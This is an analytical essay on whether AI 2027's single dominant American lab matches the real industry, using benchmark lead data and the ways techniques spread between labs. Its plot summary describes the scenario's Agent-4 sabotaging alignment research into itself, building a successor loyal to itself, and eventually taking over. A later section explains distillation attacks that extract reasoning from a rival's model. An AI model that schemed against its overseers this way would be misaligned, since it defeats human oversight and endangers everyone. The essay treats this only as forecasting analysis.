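# AI 2027's assumption of a single leading American AI company

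## OpenBrain and its rivals in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about how AI systems more capable than people might arrive, and what might follow. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI. Its main actor is OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI stays ahead of every competitor's. Critics object that the real industry has no such company, because several American firms are nearly level and new techniques reach all of them within months. The objection matters because much of the story depends on OpenBrain's lead, including the speed of events and the choices open to the American government.

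Five people wrote AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen did AI safety research and founded the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, prepared the forecasts of computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They present the scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for the kind of AI it describes, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

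In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview of August 2026, Lifland said the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be. They tried to write down the most likely outcome on the points they thought most important, such as timelines, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) and government involvement. They had to simply pick many of the smaller details. Lifland did not mention the number of leading companies among his examples of the important points.

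### Compute, weights and the research multiplier

An AI model like those in AI 2027 consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model, so theft is a large part of the plot. The weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 fill about three terabytes, and a spy service can copy them in under two hours. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

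Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. In the story, OpenBrain's Agent-0 takes 10^27, fifty times as many. A company also needs compute for experiments, and this becomes the main limit on OpenBrain's progress once its AI systems do the research, because even a hundred thousand AI researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

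AI 2027 measures how much a company's own AI speeds up its research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as its people would have done in a week and a half without AI. Because the multiplier compares a company with itself, it does not directly measure how much faster the company moves than a rival. It takes into account the time needed for experiments. It covers only algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates to be about half of AI progress; the rest comes from more compute. Compute keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about 5 times as fast.

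This could easily lead to an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI. In AI 2027, this process has limits. In its example, a multiplier of 100 would turn a yearly halving of the cost of training a given model into a halving every 3.65 days, until diminishing returns and physical limits stopped it after some five to ten halvings.

### The plot up to the vote

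In AI 2027, OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres by late 2025 and has Agent-0 on the market. It then trains Agent-1 with a focus on AI research, and in early 2026 the company makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. Agent-2 raises this multiplier to 3 in January 2027. Agent-3, in March, writes code better and much faster than the best human programmers. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, but the multiplier only reaches 4 because coding was never the only bottleneck. It rises to 10 in June and 25 in August. In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and the multiplier is about 50.

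Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain's safety team finds circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging research into its own alignment, and in October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. A committee of company managers and government officials must then decide whether OpenBrain may keep using the system, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and in 2030 the AI systems that now run the world kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and moves to a safer way of building AI, and humans remain in control.

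### Where the rivals appear

In its chapter for late 2025, AI 2027 assumes that the other companies are 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain, and the rest of the scenario depends on this assumption. None of the American rivals is named, and in that chapter they only spend heavily on their own data centres in the hope of keeping pace.

In early 2026, several competing public models match or exceed Agent-0, including one open-weight model. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which it has been using internally. An observer who compared public models just before that release would have found OpenBrain's rivals level with it or slightly ahead, even though the company already had a better model. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that OpenBrain is now making algorithmic progress faster than its competitors, but they give no figure for the difference.

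AI 2027 gives more attention to the Chinese side, where DeepCent stands in for companies such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models, and China holds about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. AI 2027 supports the six-month figure with the example of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, only a month after OpenAI's comparable o1. It puts the true gap at more than a month, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and must have had something about as good as R1 well before the launch. The same reasoning applies to any comparison of release dates, including those between American companies.

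In late 2026, as in the spring, OpenBrain's rivals seem to be catching up when it pulls away again. This time it does so largely on price, by releasing Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is easier to adapt to particular uses.

From January 2027, OpenBrain's lead is hidden from the public. The company keeps Agent-2 to itself, partly because of the dangers its safety team has found and partly because it would rather use the model for research. In February, China steals the weights, giving DeepCent a model it could not have trained in that time. In May, OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of its algorithmic ideas are simple enough to pass on in conversation. The government tightens security at OpenBrain and extends some of the same measures to the trailing firms. AI 2027 does not describe what those firms may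 already have learned this way, although it follows the leak to China down to the last remaining spy.

OpenBrain's American rivals act as a group only in July 2027. They release systems that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, which puts them about six months behind, in the middle of the original range. They see that they are losing and press for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they are too late because OpenBrain already has the President's support. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) and releases Agent-3-mini, which is far better than anything the others sell.

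For August, AI 2027 gives OpenBrain 20 per cent of the world's compute, China 10 per cent and all American companies together 70 per cent. The other American companies therefore hold 50 per cent, two and a half times OpenBrain's share. The White House considers transferring their data centres to OpenBrain if America's lead comes under threat. DeepCent is two months behind. Its AI gives it a multiplier of 10, compared with 25 for the American side, and it progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute. In September and October, when OpenBrain's managers and then the committee argue about Agent-4, the argument against stopping is that DeepCent is two months behind. Nobody in either debate mentions an American competitor.

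No American rival returns in the main text of the race ending. China's DeepCent does return. It is three months behind OpenBrain in November 2027, and in 2028 its AI makes a deal with OpenBrain's AI against the humans of both countries. The American rivals return in the slowdown ending, where the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the top five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

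### Why the authors wrote about one company

AI 2027 says it uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real firm. This explains the made-up name but not why the scenario has one clear leader.

Lifland said in 2026 that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the drafting began and that the story was hard to change later. This is easy to believe, since he told AXRP that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Kokotajlo gave him some help with it, and many of its features survived into the final version. Lifland said the team could still adjust the compute figures at the end without changing much else. But shifting the arrival of superhuman AI by a year or two, or doubling or halving the speed of the takeoff, would have required a lot of rewriting, so they made few such changes. Adding a second American company at OpenBrain's level would presumably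 have required at least as much rewriting, since it would have had to appear in nearly every chapter from 2026 on.

AI 2027's single leader partly reflects how the industry looked to the AI Futures Project in early 2024, and the work of rewriting the scenario is no evidence that this view was still right in 2025 or later. The group's later *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) says that a few companies are contending for the lead and puts two strong rivals one month behind OpenBrain.

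### The complaint that the rivals vanish

SE Gyges, a critic of the scenario, complains that AI 2027 erases every American competitor of OpenBrain, which Gyges takes to be OpenAI under another name. Gyges argues that AI 2027 settles every uncertain question the way OpenAI would want an investor to see it, including by assuming a single dominant American company. Gyges does not accuse anyone of taking money for this, but suggests that Kokotajlo absorbed OpenAI's view of the industry over several years and still sees the race that way. Gyges also thinks the leading company's identity matters, because Google, for example, would be more likely than OpenAI to keep a much better model for its own use instead of selling it to the public.

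A commenter on LessWrong replied that the rivals still exist in the scenario but have less influence because their models are weaker and AI speeds up their research less. The commenter thought the plot would work as written with another company in OpenBrain's place, and pointed to the slowdown ending, after which the rivals' researchers would probably join OpenBrain's project. In the same exchange, Gyges conceded having misread the 50 per cent speed-up of early 2026 as relative to competitors, after the commenter explained that the baseline is OpenBrain without AI. Another commenter, who had known Kokotajlo for years, objected to the talk of bias because Kokotajlo had held broadly similar views before he joined OpenAI and had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity when he left.

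The reply is correct about the text. The American rivals release models, lobby the government and own half of the world's AI compute, so they are hardly erased. But Gyges has a point about the chapters after July 2027, in which the rivals do nothing. The commenter's reason is that the rivals' models are weaker, but AI 2027 stipulates this in its late 2025 chapter, so it is not an argument that real rivals would be weaker. I would set aside the charge about motives here, since an author's bias doesn't determine whether they are right about the structure of an industry.

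### Four claims in one assumption

"OpenBrain is ahead" bundles together four claims, each of which could be true while another is false.

AI 2027 assumes that on any given day, one American company has a better AI than all the others. This claim is about the best system inside each company, which makes it hard to check. Twice in the story's 2026, rivals publicly catch up with OpenBrain, or seem to, while it remains ahead in private. Evidence that several companies' released models score about the same therefore counts against the claim, but does not refute it without some estimate of how far each company's internal models are ahead of its released ones.

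The lead must also last. In AI 2027, OpenBrain stays 3 to 9 months ahead for more than two years. This can be measured as a calendar lead, the time a follower needs to reach what the leader can do today. If the best model came from a different company every few months, each new leader might be four months ahead of somebody, but no company would be in OpenBrain's position. Any route by which techniques spread between companies therefore bears on whether one company could keep the lead, and AI 2027 seems to acknowledge one such route in its remark about parties and housemates.

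AI 2027 also claims that a lead of the same length is worth more as AI speeds up research. If each of its multipliers for research speed holds until the next one given, six months of OpenBrain's progress at the early 2026 multiplier of 1.5 equal nine months of ordinary human research on algorithms. The six months from January to the end of June 2027, at multipliers of 3, then 4, then 10, equal about 28 months. The American rivals are still roughly as far behind in calendar time as they were at the start, but by this measure the capability gap between their systems and OpenBrain's on the same day has grown about threefold. DeepCent's two-month lag in August 2027 equals about 20 months of ordinary research, more than twice what its six-month lag equaled a year earlier. These estimates depend on the multipliers, which are guesses, and on the followers getting less help from their weaker AI than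 the leader gets from its own. The gap could close again if followers could easily copy the leader's results, or if the leader ran into the diminishing returns that AI 2027 predicts.

Last, the leader can be given its rivals' resources. This happens only in the slowdown ending, where it raises the company's share of the world's AI compute from a fifth to about half. Whether this is plausible depends more on law and politics than on technology. AI 2027 expresses unease about the step in a note, saying that if the heads of the other companies resisted, carrying it out would be "a huge political and legal nightmare".

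## How far ahead the leading American lab really is

AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's rivals 3 to 9 months behind it. Checking this calendar lead against real companies requires a more exact definition. Let L(t) and F(t) be the capabilities of the leader's and follower's best systems on day t. The calendar lead is the shortest wait s for which F(t + s) is at least L(t), and the capability gap is L(t) − F(t). If both companies improve at the same steady rate, the gap equals that rate multiplied by the lead.

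Real companies improve in jumps, so the capability gap often doesn't match the calendar lead. OpenAI released o1, its first full reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), on 17 December 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gives o1 a score of 142.7 on its scale of general capability. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best rival model available that day, has 135.2, which makes the gap 7.5 points. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 7.5 points is more than six months of ordinary progress. But Google's best model improved by more than 9 points in about three and a half months and passed o1 on 31 March 2025, so the calendar lead was little more than half of what the gap suggested.

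The conversion from points to months also depends on how fast the whole field is moving. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, so a 3-point gap equaled six months. The same gap now equals about two and a half months. At the current pace, AI 2027's range of 3 to 9 months corresponds to a gap of roughly 3.5 to 10.5 points.

### What each measure misses

Most comparisons of AI companies start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that anyone with access to a model can use to score it. An index combines many benchmarks into one number, which gives the capability gap between companies on any day. Indexes leave out models that a company has not released, and a company can train its models towards the tests. The choice of benchmarks can also change which company ranks first.

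This happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages about ten benchmarks and changes the mix between versions. In the table in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which uses version 4.1.1, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7 and Astra scores 61.2. On the version in use by 9 September, both models score 53 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). OpenAI's measured progress also depends on the version, since Astra scores 0.3 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the older one and 6 points above it on the newer one.

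Measuring how long a rival takes to match a given model avoids part of this problem, because it only requires knowing which of two models is better. But the lag can't be measured until the rival catches up, and it depends on when companies choose to release their models. In December 2025, OpenAI paused other projects and rushed out GPT-5.2 in response to Google's Gemini 3, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*. GPT-5.2 Pro passed Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch's scale 23 days after Google's release. OpenAI can't have built the model in 23 days, so the gap partly reflects when it chose to release.

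Another measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR estimates for leading models. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time, and it is easier to picture than index points. Epoch AI estimates that 5 points on its index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index launched, so a gap like o1's would mean that the leader could handle tasks nearly three times as long. But the horizon rests mostly on software tasks, and it is no longer useful for comparing models once they can complete nearly everything in the set. Epoch AI also found that progress on the index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, while progress on the horizon sped up by 40 per cent that October, so a gap converts into months differently on each measure.

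Revenue shows what customers will pay for, including reliability and convenience, which benchmarks measure poorly. It also reflects sales teams, existing contracts and brand. Revenue is the weakest of these measures as evidence for or against OpenBrain, because a company that keeps its best model for its own research earns nothing directly from that model.

In the September comparison, Astra matched Fable 5.1's score at $3.26 per task, against $7.63 for Fable. If those prices reflect the companies' own costs, which they may not, OpenAI could run more than twice as many tasks for the same money. In AI 2027, hundreds of thousands of AI copies do the research, so a cost difference that large would give OpenAI an advantage even with equal scores.

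### Harms's objection and the replies

In April 2025, the month AI 2027 came out, Max Harms's *Thoughts on AI 2027* disputed its assumption that one company would lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, published the article as his personal view. Harms admired the scenario and agreed with much of it, but he thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were "largely within spitting distance of each other", and that it was very wrong to treat the rivals as three or more months behind. He wrote that OpenAI had once been the clear front-runner but no longer was. He expected the race to stay close because people and ideas would move between the companies.

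Harms also expected all three companies to have agents comparable to Agent-1 by the end of 2025, perhaps only internally, and thought that any agents from Meta, xAI or DeepSeek would probably be noticeably worse. For January 2027, he predicted that rivals would be training agents less than two months behind the front-runner's. For August 2027, when AI 2027 has OpenBrain pulling far ahead of everyone, he predicted no clear front-runner.

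Kokotajlo conceded part of this in a reply. He said the AI Futures Project does not lump the companies together in its wargames. Over the previous six months he had realised the race was closer than he had thought, which counted against this part of AI 2027, but he still called a single leader a reasonable guess. He thought the race was close because OpenAI had faltered, and that regression to the mean would give one company a lead of a couple of months again within a few years.

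Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusual result to be followed by a more ordinary one. An argument from regression to the mean works only if a close race is the unusual state, which has to be checked against the record. A lead of a couple of months is already shorter than the three-month minimum in AI 2027. By August 2026, Eli Lifland was telling the podcast AXRP that a close race was now more likely.

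### How Epoch's index works

Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best public record for testing these claims because it puts models from 2023 to 2026 on one scale. No single benchmark could do this, since tests that distinguished between the 2023 models are now too easy, and tests that distinguish between the 2026 models would have given every earlier model a score near zero.

The index solves this by estimating two things together: how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. It treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the model's capability. In the usual form of such a curve,

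score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(E − b))),

where E is the model's ECI, b is the difficulty of the benchmark and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose E equals b is expected to score 50 per cent. Far above or below b, the curve is flat, and a score near 0 or 100 per cent says little about which model is better. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a computer can find the values that fit all the scores best. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI.

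Epoch AI set the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. These values are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful. In theory, a ten-point difference is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

Faults in the benchmarks carry over to the index. Some scores come from developers, who may report the flattering ones, and Epoch offsets this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. A specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its field. Epoch also refits the whole index as new results come in. This can change old scores slightly, which matters because the differences between the leading companies are often small.

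### Who has been in front

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. According to Epoch AI, 17 models held the top place between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Epoch counted models, so a company that beat its own record counted as a new leader. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* is therefore misleading if its statement that the lead "changed hands 17 times" means that one company replaced another each time.

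A later table from Epoch AI, with data as of 1 September 2026, can be used to measure how long each company, rather than each model, held the lead. It lists 17 record-setting models after GPT-4. In eight cases one OpenAI model replaced another, and in the other nine the lead passed to a different company. The median time a company held the lead was twelve weeks, but OpenAI held it three times for about six or seven months.

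Of the 915 days between Claude 3 Opus's release and 1 September 2026, OpenAI led for 668, or 73 per cent, Anthropic for 208 and Google for 39. Between September 2024, when it released its first reasoning models, and June 2026, OpenAI lost first place only twice, both times to Google, and regained it after 16 and 23 days. One of those losses came on 31 March 2025, so Google was ahead on the index when AI 2027 appeared three days later. Harms's statement that OpenAI was no longer the clear front-runner reflected an unusual few weeks.

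This is closer to the OpenBrain story than you would guess from the seven-week figure. One American company was in front most of the time, and rivals who caught up soon fell behind again. But the leads were modest. OpenAI set ten records with reasoning models, which scored a median of 3.2 points above the best rival model on the day of release, or just under three months of progress at the recent pace. Epoch's 90 per cent intervals usually extend 2 or 3 points either side of a score, so some of these leads may not have been real.

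The most recent change of leader was so narrow that it appears in one version of the table but not in another. In the September table, Claude Fable 5 took the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro on 9 June 2026, by 162.5 points to 161.7. The earlier count, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced on 8 July, used a table in which GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead by 0.3 points. If OpenAI is counted as the leader for that summer, its share of the 915 days rises to 82 per cent.

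### How long rivals took to catch up

A lab can be in front most of the time without being 3 months ahead. The table below uses Epoch's September data to show how long each rival took to release a model that outscored a given OpenAI model.

| OpenAI model | Released | Google | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 3.4 months | 5.1 months | 6.7 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 3.4 months | 6.0 months | 6.4 months |
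| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | not after 4.3 months | 1.5 months | not after 4.3 months |

AI 2027's claim fits o1 and GPT-5 well. Each rival took between 3 and 9 months to catch up, and xAI trailed the other two, as Harms expected. But the scenario's claim covers every rival, so the nearest one matters most. The nearest rival took barely longer than the three-month minimum for o1 and GPT-5, and Anthropic took only half that time to pass GPT-5.5 Pro.

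Small differences in score can move these dates by months. Claude Opus 4.5 came within 0.03 points of GPT-5 in November 2025, 3.6 months after GPT-5's release, but Anthropic did not pass GPT-5 until Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the table lists 6.0 months. The dates are also uncertain, since the two Epoch tables differ by six days on when Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1.

These three models could also be unrepresentative, since o1 had the second-longest time at the top of any model. The same calculation for all ten of OpenAI's record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro, gives a median of 108 days, or about three and a half months, before another company passed them. The shortest time was 42 days and the longest 216. If coming within half a point counts as catching up, the median falls to about three months.

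For most of this period, OpenAI's released models were around three months ahead of the nearest competitor, at the bottom of AI 2027's range. Harms was too confident in calling a three-month lead "very wrong", at least for publicly available models. The median stay at the top, seven weeks, understates the lead because OpenAI often replaced its own model before anyone else had matched it. A typical OpenBrain lead of six months has little support, though. Only one of the ten models, o3, went that long without a rival passing it, and xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 in less than three months.

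Kokotajlo's appeal to regression to the mean makes a return to a clear lead look likely if GPT-4's year in front was part of the normal pattern. GPT-4 looks more like an exception, though, because no model since has led for even a third as long. The average since 2024 supports a lead of a couple of months or slightly more, but gives no reason to expect a return to six months.

### The releases of late 2026

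On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's table had two companies almost level and the others months behind. Anthropic's Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model by less than a point, or about three weeks at the usual pace. Google's best released model was 5.4 points behind Fable 5, xAI's was 6.3 and Meta's 7.3, which is between four and a half and just over six months. Epoch estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A scenario based on this table would have put two companies in OpenBrain's position, with the others 3 to 9 months behind.

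Other measures also showed that the top two were close. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within a point of Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's second most capable model, behind Fable 5. GPT-5.5 cost a little over half as much per task. GPT-6 Astra later tied with Fable 5.1 or trailed it, depending on the version of the index.

By November the third company had caught up. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The next day's report, Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), gives scores from version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index:

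| Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI | 57 |

OpenAI's best score rose by 5 points in the ten or eleven weeks between its two Astra models. At that rate, Anthropic's 3-point lead equals about six weeks of progress, and Google's 5-point deficit equals about ten. These conversions are rough, because nobody has shown that a point on this index means the same at every level. Even so, both Anthropic and Google had passed OpenAI's September flagship by mid-November.

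OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives a different order. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2, at 5 per cent of the cost, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps. Mynavi News noted that the comparison leaves out nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 had switched to a substitute model. A company chooses which results go into its launch post, so the independent index is better evidence of general capability. But one company leads on an average of many tests and another leads by a similar margin on a test of long professional tasks, so which lab is ahead depends on the test.

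The lead may also be changing hands more often. Using Epoch's data, with the record at 174, Globaia counts 12 changes of lead between labs since GPT-4. The September table, with the record at 162.5, has nine. If Globaia counts the same way, the lead changed hands three more times after June 2026, as many as in the twelve months through the end of that June. Harms's description of the race was arguably premature when he wrote it, but it fits late 2026 well.

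### Models that the public has not seen

All of these comparisons use released models, so a defender of AI 2027 could accept them all and reply that the leading lab is hiding how far ahead it is, as OpenBrain does in the scenario.

The leader's true lead depends on how long each company holds a finished model before releasing it, as well as on the gap between their releases. Suppose the follower releases a matching model p months after the leader does. If the leader held its model for h₁ months and the follower held its model for h₂, the follower finished p + h₁ − h₂ months after the leader. The true lead is longer than the public one only if the leader holds its models longer than the follower does. If both wait two months, the true lead is also p months.

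The clearest case of a withheld model in 2026 came from Anthropic, while OpenAI had the highest score on the index. In April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. It restricted access, and partners in the Project Glasswing programme were using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release. The effects seem to have been large. Epoch AI reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos.

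Epoch's tables have no score for Mythos Preview, so they show Anthropic nearly 6 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in late April, even though Anthropic had this stronger model, which few people could use. If Epoch had been able to score it, OpenAI's last long run at the top might have ended weeks earlier.

Yet the hidden lead was short, at least in cybersecurity, where Anthropic was most worried about the model. Mythos Preview had completed a cyber range (a simulated network on which testers practise attacks) run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI. In May, GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, completed the same range. Since both models finished it, the range can't show which is better, and Mythos Preview may have kept an advantage on harder targets. But the ability that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release widely was available from a competitor within about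 a month.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest risk level for cyber abilities in its safety framework. It began releasing the model in early September. By then Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, scored 78.5 per cent.

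For at least four weeks, OpenAI's best model was well beyond anything it was selling. Epoch's record showed Anthropic in front throughout August. An observer who relied on that record could have underestimated OpenAI, as the public underestimates OpenBrain in AI 2027's early 2026, just before OpenBrain releases Agent-1. But Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at almost the same time as OpenAI released Astra, and Fable 5.1 matched or beat Astra on the general index, so Anthropic presumably had a comparable model internally in August too.

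In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and warned that those without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. The manuscripts suggest that the model is much better at mathematics than any public model, but they are weaker evidence of a lead over rivals' private models. Google DeepMind also has an unreleased system for mathematics, which Epoch AI lists as AI co-mathematician, without a score. Results in mathematics are also little evidence of whether a model would be equally far ahead at AI research, the ability that matters in AI 2027.

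These cases show that gaps of a month or more between internal and released models are normal, and that at least two companies have them. Competition shortens the gaps, as it did when OpenAI hurried to respond to Gemini 3. The MIRI author expected this pressure to last through 2027, because companies need to show their models to attract investors and staff. Safety worries lengthen the gaps, and they delayed both Mythos Preview and Astra.

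If Anthropic's public lead over OpenAI was roughly six weeks, based on the mid-November scores, a true lead of three months would require Anthropic to hold back finished models about seven weeks longer than OpenAI does. That is possible, since outsiders rarely learn when a company finished training a model. But the two delays that are partly visible, Anthropic's with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's with Astra, both appear to have lasted weeks or a few months, and neither company is clearly more secretive.

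## How techniques spread from one lab to another

OpenAI's released models usually stayed ahead for only about three months, so each advance spreads to its competitors fairly quickly. Max Harms called this a "slipstream", after the pocket of air behind a fast vehicle in which a follower keeps up with less effort, and he expected it to persist. Researchers change employers, people talk at parties, companies publish results and spies steal them. Gatlen Culp, who wrote another long response to AI 2027, similarly noted that other companies can use OpenBrain's released models and may get hold of its papers and staff. He added that elite researchers are scarce and take time to settle in, so money alone can't buy a large lead in talent.

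These routes differ in how much they carry and in how easily the leader can close them.

### Papers, staff and talk

Other labs can learn a method from a published paper without repeating many of the experiments that failed. The best-known example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Google researchers published it in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI released the first GPT, which used it.

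A company can stop publishing its techniques, and the leading ones have gone some way towards that. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, partly because of competition. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months. That is longer than most of OpenAI's recent leads, so a rival who waited for the paper would usually be too late. But this secrecy has had no clear effect on the race. GPT-4 led for almost a year after its report, and leads since then have been much shorter, even though companies publish less.

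Employees who move between labs bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as how to keep a huge training run stable or which ideas seemed promising but failed. Californian law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Confidentiality agreements still apply, but they protect files better than an employee's judgement about what works. Anthropic is the strongest example of this kind of transfer. Its founders in 2021 were former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, who had led research there, and several people who had worked on GPT-3. Three years later, its Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, which had long led Epoch's index.

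In the summer of 2025, Meta hired a group of researchers from its competitors, including several whom OpenAI had credited with foundational work on o1. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, became chief scientist of Meta's new AI lab. In September 2026, Meta's best model was still about six months behind the leader on Epoch's index. Nobody knows where Meta would have been without these researchers, so this doesn't measure the effect of hiring them, but it shows that a company can hire people who have the knowledge and still be behind.

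Informal talk usually conveys only a hint about what to try. It also leaves few records, and the documented cases are mostly leaks to journalists. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve some mathematical problems, and in July 2024 it described a reasoning project called Strawberry. Anyone at a rival company could have learned from these reports, months before o1, that OpenAI was working on reasoning and thought it promising, but the reports did not explain how to reproduce the work.

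### Distillation through a public interface

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the technique in 2015, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In its original form, the student model learns from all the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to possible answers. A paying customer usually sees only the text that the teacher produces, so a competitor has less information to train on.

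The competitor begins by choosing a skill, such as fixing faults in software, and preparing thousands of tasks that need it. It sends these to the teacher through the ordinary interface and stores the replies. Then it filters them, for instance by running the code and keeping whatever passes its tests. Finally, it trains the student to give the remaining replies to the same tasks. If x_i is a task, y_i the teacher's reply and N the number of examples, training adjusts the student's weights θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

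L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i)

Here p_θ(y_i | x_i) is the probability that the student would produce the teacher's reply. L gets smaller as this probability rises.

The teacher can also score answers the student produces, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) then makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude in this way. It also describes prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Such prompts get around the hiding of a model's reasoning, but they return a plausible reconstruction that may differ from how the model actually reached the answer.

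Sometimes a few thousand replies from one model are enough to be useful in training another. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 in 2024. They turned these into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

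Distillation transfers skills that show up in the teacher model's replies, including habits of reasoning and tool use, but not the teacher's weights, design or training code. A small student model may also be unable to learn everything the teacher can do. Anthropic also warned that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In a race between companies, the main limit is that a distiller learns what the leader's model can do but not how the leader would build the next one. Distillation therefore helps a company that is far behind more than one that is nearly level.

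### Reasoning models, from o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 in December. It said that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model's reasoning, and that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the training method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, and gave competitive advantage as one reason. Competitors therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what it was, but had to find the details themselves. Six of them released reasoning models within five and a half months of o1-preview's release.

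| Model | Company | Released | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

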